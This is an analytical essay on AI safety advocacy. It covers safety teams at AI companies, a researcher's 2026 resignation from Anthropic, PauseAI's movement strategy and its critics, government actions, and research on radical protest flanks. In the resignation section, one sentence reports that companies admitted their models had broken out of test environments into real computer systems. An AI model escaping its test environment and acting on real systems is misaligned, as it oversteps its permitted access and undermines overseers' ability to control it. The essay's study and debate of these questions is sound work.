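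Five of McLean's interviewees thought it was probably bad that OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind existed, although concern about safety had helped to inspire all three. Daniel Filan remarked that if the three biggest oil companies had been founded by people worried about climate change, you might suspect something had gone wrong. Three interviewees called the field too cosy with these companies. The companies' safety staff may want their employer to beat its rivals, and their contracts limit what they can say about it, in some cases for life.

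To prove the charge, critics would have to show that the companies would move more slowly, or face tighter rules, without their safety teams, and nobody can run that experiment. Company researchers also tend to have better access to the newest models, and one interviewee thought OpenAI had done some good by releasing ChatGPT because it got policymakers' attention. The damage to trust is easier to see, because outsiders can't tell which results a company chose not to publish.

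### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic complicates the argument for both strategies. Coxon, then 27, resigned on 8 September 2026 and announced it in seven posts on X, accusing Anthropic and OpenAI of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Huamani (2026) reports in *‘Gambling with our lives’* that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. A blog post from five days after the resignation, *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), put the total at 169 million views.

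Coxon had this audience partly because of the job. A stranger could have posted the same words to very little effect. But Coxon was not an eminent safety scientist. Coxon had worked in pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of text, for three years across the two companies, only four months of them at Anthropic. Jan Leike, who had jointly led OpenAI's main alignment team, had a far stronger scientific reputation when he resigned in 2024, but by paddo's count he got one twenty-eighth of the views. Timing must explain some of the difference, because when Coxon posted, both companies had recently admitted that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems.

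In an interview for Axios' *Scoop*, Coxon described leaving two months before any Anthropic shares would have vested, which also makes the warning harder to dismiss as marketing. However, Coxon still held a stake in OpenAI. Coxon had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but feared that it would under pressure. The warning is weak scientific evidence because it is testimony about what people in the industry believe and where their incentives lead.

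Former colleagues took Coxon more seriously than cryobiologists had taken cryonicists. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree", and then published a plan to keep building. This is a strong example for people who make the charge of cover. But the people best placed to dismiss the warning also endorsed most of it in public.

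The episode therefore undermines the claim that speakers always lose the respect of experts when they reach a mass audience. But it gives little support to the idea that researchers should routinely become campaigners, because Coxon could resign from Anthropic only once and the next person to do it will probably get less attention.

### What a division of labour requires

Bengio combines scientific standing with a public voice in another way. He warns openly about the dangers of AI but, according to Fournes rather than Bengio himself, deliberately keeps "some distance" from PauseAI to protect a middle-ground position. Fournes admits that this caution reduces PauseAI's visible support, but seems to accept that in exchange for having respected scientists in the middle.

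This arrangement needs someone who can speak for the science without speaking for the campaign. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) proposes that NeurIPS, the leading AI conference, should help researchers work out what they agree on and then tell the public. Campaigners could quote the result, as long as they included the parts that didn't support their case.

Outsiders would also need a way to check the research. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) suggests requiring researchers to share their materials publicly and disclose how they tried to break their own systems. This would make the field less dependent on reputation and personal trust. These requirements would be hardest to enforce inside the companies, where communications staff have a say in what gets published.

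Most people would also have to stick to their roles. PauseAI normally respects this division by leaving the detailed case to specialists, but the appeal to drop everything in September went against it, even if the interruption was meant to last only a few days. A researcher who spent that week demanding a pause on television would have returned to work with a public position to defend, and would have found it harder to write a paper suggesting that the danger was smaller than expected.

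## What public pressure can win, and who ends up steering it

Campaigners accept some risk to accuracy and scientific standing because they think experts can't win strong AI laws by persuasion alone. Their opponents doubt that a movement would win useful laws, and fear that its founders would lose control of it.

### The case for a constituency

The argument for building a constituency has three premises. Politicians do what they expect others to reward. The AI industry already has the money and organisation to reward and punish them. Public concern about AI is widespread, but politicians can ignore it until someone organises it.

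PauseAI's 2026 case for a movement starts with an imaginary member of the European Parliament. An expert briefs her on catastrophic risk and mostly convinces her, but she does nothing. Acting would mean fighting an industry her government is courting, and no voters have written to her about the issue. PauseAI says that at its Brussels conference a real MEP, Saskia Bricmont, agreed with its position but asked for more public support. PauseAI benefits from telling this story, and asking for more public support may be a polite way of saying no.

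The evidence that the industry is organised is much stronger. Transformer reports that Leading the Future, a network of pro-AI political funds, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. It promises to support candidates who share its agenda and oppose those who don't. By spring 2026 it claimed to have raised $140 million.

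Holly Elmore's 2023 case for public advocacy supported the third premise with a poll in which 76% of American adults worried about extinction from machine intelligence. Such worries don't necessarily reach politicians. A PauseAI volunteer in Australia recalls a politician's aide saying that no constituent had ever raised AI, although surveys at the time found that about four in five people were concerned about it. A single letter from a volunteer in Tasmania was enough to get an MP to offer a meeting. If nobody else is writing, a few people can get a meeting without a mass movement, though winning a politician's vote is much harder.

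Elmore also expected outside pressure to help people on the inside. In animal welfare, the Humane League campaigns against the meat producer Tyson Foods, while the more conciliatory Good Food Institute praises Tyson for investing in meat grown without slaughter. AI companies under similar pressure might invite independent evaluators in to improve their image. Elmore counted bureaucratic delay as a benefit too. US federal agencies take an average of 3.4 years to assess a project's environmental effects, and a few years' delay would matter a great deal if dangerous AI were five years away. Elmore conceded that it is hard to prove that advocacy caused a particular social change.

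### Leicht's objections and the replies

In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, Leicht argues that a movement would soon stop being useful to AI safety, because good AI policy keeps changing with the technology. Leicht thinks campaigners who had organised around a halt at the level of GPT-4 would have had an unworkable demand by 2025. A small policy organisation can drop an outdated proposal quickly, but when a movement drops one, the people who marched for it may feel betrayed and the movement may split.

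Elmore would avoid this problem by leaving the details to legislators, but that gives them a lot of discretion. Leicht points out that many policies would satisfy voters who "want AI regulation" without making anyone safer from a loss of control. A politician could pass one of those and get as much credit from voters as for a policy that reduced the risk.

A specific demand makes that harder. Fournes argues that it also protects a movement against capture, in which other causes or more skilled political actors take over its energy. This is plausible, since anyone who wanted to turn PauseAI into a campaign against data centres would have to explain why its members should stop asking for a pause.

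But the demand that protects the movement may go out of date. "Pause" has lasted better than "stop at GPT-4" because it doesn't include a threshold, but a treaty would need one. A treaty that restricted only a few companies with enormous computing clusters would miss much of the danger if small groups learned to train equally capable models cheaply. PauseAI's leaders say they would then back something else, but whether thousands of supporters would follow them is untested.

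A precise slogan also does little to stop companies from shaping the rules once officials start drafting them. One critic of PauseAI imagined AI companies setting up a sham body to regulate themselves and getting it a seat on the panel that enforces the pause. The panel would then stop everyone else's research and exempt the companies' own work as "safety research". The critic compared this to the Interstate Commerce Commission, which Congress created to restrain American railways but which the railways may have used to suppress competition.

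PauseAI replied that policy specialists should look for such loopholes in advance. It also said that at a meeting of its national chapters, someone with experience of climate campaigning spotted a similar trick within minutes. That is encouraging, but catching a mistake in a friendly meeting is much easier than beating a lobbyist. A better reply is that companies can also capture rules that experts negotiate in private, so the danger counts against any regulation, not only against movements.

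Success would also be hard to recognize. Road-safety campaigners can use death counts to decide when to move on from seatbelts to speed limits, but there is no comparable way to measure reductions in the risk of extinction. Some apparent victories may even be harmful. If a company stopped selling its most advanced model but kept using it internally, protesters might celebrate while the danger grew. A treaty with inspectors would be a visible achievement, but campaigners still wouldn't know how much the risk had fallen.

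Leicht also worries that sponsored support looks fake. Politicians treat a few thousand campaigners as a sign that many more voters feel the same way, so the campaigners lose much of their value if a donor recruited them. According to Leicht, senior officials in the Trump administration were already tracing the money behind AI safety groups in 2025 and dismissing advice that they could link to major funders. *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots* (Eastman, 2026), a post on a conservative blog, described protests in San Francisco, Bellevue and Poland as manufactured. One blog post doesn't show that legislators believe this. PauseAI's tiny budget is some defence against the accusation, but it would be a weaker one if the group got the funding it wants.

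Leicht points to Encode as a model for narrower groups, citing its progress in combining youth advocacy with laws against child sexual abuse material, and suggests similar groups for workers and artists. Alex McCoy of Humans First calls this kind of caution "anti-politics". McCoy told Transformer that Congress will deal with AI one way or another, and the constituencies that organise will shape the result.

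### Pressure to look good

Public pressure can also change which safety work companies do. For this reason, a participant in a 2023 online debate about pausing AI opposed a public campaign, though they supported private advocacy to companies and officials. Much of the best alignment research is technical and hard to explain, so a company that needs to reassure the public may fund work that is easier to advertise. In the extreme case, compliance and public-relations staff would replace the safety team.

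The same could happen to laws. If the public turned against reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method of training models on people's judgements of their answers, governments might restrict it heavily. Companies might then switch to letting AI systems improve themselves, which the participant considered much more dangerous. Environmentalists have had a similar problem with bans on plastic straws, which are popular but do little.

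Elmore hopes pressure would have the opposite effect and open companies to outside evaluators, and both effects could occur together. A demand to pause is harder to satisfy with publicity than a demand to "take safety seriously", because a company either trains its next model or doesn't. But companies can respond to either demand with words. *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, by the protest organisers Irreplaceable, quotes Dario Amodei of Anthropic calling for slower progress four days after Jacob Coxon resigned, and Sam Altman of OpenAI warning two days later that humanity could lose control of the future to AI. Such statements are useful to campaigners, but they don't show that either company changed its research.

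### The Senate, export controls and Burnham

In 2025 the US Senate voted 99–1 against a federal moratorium on state AI laws. Leicht credits public opposition, which the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn channelled, and says PauseAI's part "paled dramatically" beside Bannon's. Leicht thinks the opposition was influential because it looked spontaneous, and that the moratorium's supporters could have discredited it if AI safety groups had spent the previous year organising the populist right.

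The vote supports the premise that politicians respond to organised voters, but AI safety campaigners can claim little credit for it, since Bannon already had a large political following. The margin is also weaker evidence than it seems, because senators have a strong reason to join the winning side once they know which it is. It's usually easier to block a law than to pass one, let alone to negotiate a treaty.

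The US government has also acted against an AI company with no obvious pressure from a public movement. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) argues that this and similar interventions amount to a licensing system in practice. Critics of PauseAI concluded that a few people with contacts in the White House have more influence than a crowd.

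Fournes conceded that politicians sometimes act without a constituency, but argued that leaders won't maintain an international pause unless voters push them to, because it would hurt a powerful industry and limit the government's own pursuit of supremacy. Fournes added that when one leader acts overnight, another can reverse the decision just as quickly. Anthropic's models were back on 1 July, nineteen days after the order. That fits Fournes's claim, though the government may simply have got what it wanted.

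Campaigners can more plausibly claim some credit in Britain. In September 2026 Fournes urged the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to announce a summit on a pause treaty. On 30 November, nine days after PauseAI's largest rally, Burnham called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon start to improve itself without human direction. According to the Prime Minister's Office, Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks, independent checks and beneficial use.

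None of those four things is a pause, so Burnham took up the campaigners' concern but not their demand. Burnham also wants international principles before a British AI law (*Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, Business Quarter, 2026). The timing suggests that campaigners may have helped, but Coxon's resignation and the companies' own warnings would have reached Downing Street without a rally. An official's account of how letters or protests had changed the plan would be much better evidence than the timing.

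### Who joins a big tent

The people who join a movement may care about something other than extinction. In a 2025 Seismic poll, every demographic group ranked existential risk last among its concerns about AI, according to Transformer. This is consistent with Elmore's 76%, because someone can tell a pollster that extinction worries them and still care more about their job. The ranking is probably a better guide than the 76% to what will bring people to a protest or change their vote.

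More than 40 organisations with very different concerns endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which calls for keeping humans in charge of AI. They included the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders, the Progressive Democrats of America, ControlAI and PauseAI. Such varied support makes it harder for politicians to dismiss AI safety as the concern of a few technologists. However, signing is easy and doesn't commit an organisation's members to do anything.

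The nationwide walkout to "Freeze AI" on 20 October 2026 asked people to do more. KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) reports that Irreplaceable, which climate activists and leaders from civil rights groups and unions had launched in August, organised rallies across 50 US cities and campuses. About two dozen people came to OpenAI's office in San Francisco. News 12's *Students across New York join nationwide ‘AI freeze’ walkout* (2026) reports dozens at one New York campus. No national count seems to exist. If 50 places had each drawn 25 to 50 people, the total would have been 1,250 to 2,500, but two places are too few for a reliable estimate. The walkout does not appear to have led to any legislation so far.

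Irreplaceable's message still includes extinction, but alongside many other concerns. It promises Americans "a say", "a stake" and "a slowdown", and only the slowdown is about existential risk. One sign in San Francisco read "Water For People, Not Data Centers". The walkout's partners, which included the Sunrise Movement and Women's March, also leaned much further to the left than the declaration's signatories. Elmore had warned in 2023 that a pause could become identified with one party, for example if Donald Trump endorsed it and his opponents rejected it for that reason. Elmore's remedy was a diverse coalition, but a coalition drawn mostly from one side makes the problem worse.

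PauseAI has the same mixture of motives on a smaller scale. A director of PauseAI Australia estimates that about half of those who join care much less about extinction than about other problems with AI. The chapter accepts them and keeps its message to politicians and journalists on extinction. PauseAI hasn't always kept to that message. At the London march in February 2026, one participant complained that PauseAI's speaker never mentioned extinction. PauseAI later wrote that at the assembly after the march, people who had come about present-day harms "converged on the pause ask of their own accord". The same participant said there had been no convergence and that each table had only listed its worries.

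San Francisco's protest in March 2026 had the opposite problem. *Reflections on the largest AI safety protest in US history* reports that most of the crowd already thought AI was likely to kill everyone, and that nearly all of them came because they knew someone else going. Recruiting through friends keeps the message consistent, but it limits a movement to people its members already know. *You should come to the AI protest* argues for a compromise in which people worried about water, child safety or extinction march together for a single demand, a conditional pause. Whether this works depends on what organisers do when a politician offers the water campaigners a deal on water.

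Some campaigners on present-day harms have the reverse fear, that talk of extinction will distract people from biased or abusive AI. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in three online experiments (*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, 2025). The 10,800 participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms or emphasised its benefits. Reading about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which remained the greater concern.

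That is good news for a broad coalition, because members don't seem to have a fixed amount of worry to divide up. But legislators have limited time and funders limited money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, notes that the experiments don't show what happens to funding and regulators' attention. Leicht's fear is also about what organisers and politicians will choose, which a survey of people reading headlines can't settle.

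### The radical flank

The larger a movement grows, the less its leaders can control what people do in its name. Its most confrontational part, the radical flank, could help the moderates by making them look reasonable by comparison, or harm them by making the whole movement look dangerous.

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) tested both possibilities in two experiments with 2,772 participants. In the first, participants read about an animal rights group whose goals and tactics varied between versions. The group wanted either better conditions on farms or an end to all use of animals. It either marched peacefully or blocked traffic, threw blood over delivery trucks and sometimes advocated violence against farmers. Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate group. The second experiment did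 the same with climate groups.

Average support for the moderate group rose when the other group used radical tactics, from 5.01 to 5.25 in the first experiment and, on a different scale, from 69.3 to 73.2 in the second. Both gains are small, about a seventh of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how much individual answers vary. Radical tactics also lowered support for the group that used them. In the first experiment it fell from 3.94 to 2.99, about four times as much as the moderates gained.

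Radical demands had no such benefit without radical tactics. This matters for AI because Elmore had argued that calling for a pause would make milder regulation seem moderate. The experiments measured support for groups, not laws, so they don't refute Elmore's argument, but they don't support it either. Simpson and colleagues also warn that participants read about the two groups in quick succession, which encourages comparison, and that in real politics opponents may deliberately link moderates to radicals.

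Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024), in *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations*, looked for the effect outside the laboratory by surveying 1,415 people in Britain before and after Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25, London's ring road, in 2022. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also became more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group. Climate Emergency Fund's *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026) reports that overall support for Friends of the Earth rose 3.3 percentage points, from 50.4% to 53.7%. Other news may have contributed to the rise, and the study had no unexposed comparison group because anyone in Britain could have heard about the protests.

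Other researchers haven't always found this benefit. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* reports that actions such as blocking public transport and damaging infrastructure reduced support for the activists and for policies such as a carbon tax, and didn't help a moderate group. In a survey experiment on climate protests, Joly found that people disliked obstruction, but it didn't significantly change their support for the activists' goals. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two more studies with a similar result, one of 178 Australian students and one of 511 people in Britain. Disruption fairly reliably makes disruptive activists less popular, but its effect on the rest of the movement is uncertain.

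On 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. Transformer reports that he had written online about existential risk and had reportedly posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public Discord over about two years. PauseAI said it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment".

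The research on radical flanks is a poor guide to this attack, because the M25 protests were non-violent and the experiments described organised groups, not one person accused of attacking someone's home. Leicht accepts that radicals can benefit moderates, but only if the public sees the two as separate. He doubts that AI safety groups can achieve this, since they share funders and most people know little about them. PauseAI's condemnation was necessary for that separation but may not have been enough, because news reports could still mention the group's name beside the suspect's.

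Separation is also difficult because moderates sometimes use extreme language. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, parted ways with John Sherman a little over two weeks after hiring him to lead its public engagement. According to Transformer, clips had surfaced in which Sherman told podcast listeners that people should respond to the AI race by setting fire to the companies' labs. Sherman regretted the wording and said he had meant that people would reasonably want to shut the work down.

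Transformer suggests that organising may prevent violence by giving angry people something else to do, and notes that decades of climate campaigning have led to fewer attacks on oil executives than one might expect if frightening messages reliably radicalised people. That is a reason to welcome newcomers and set firm rules for them, but the public may still associate separate groups with each other. PauseAI and PauseAI US have different leaders, yet one sympathetic reader told PauseAI that the public would keep treating them as the same group unless one changed its name.
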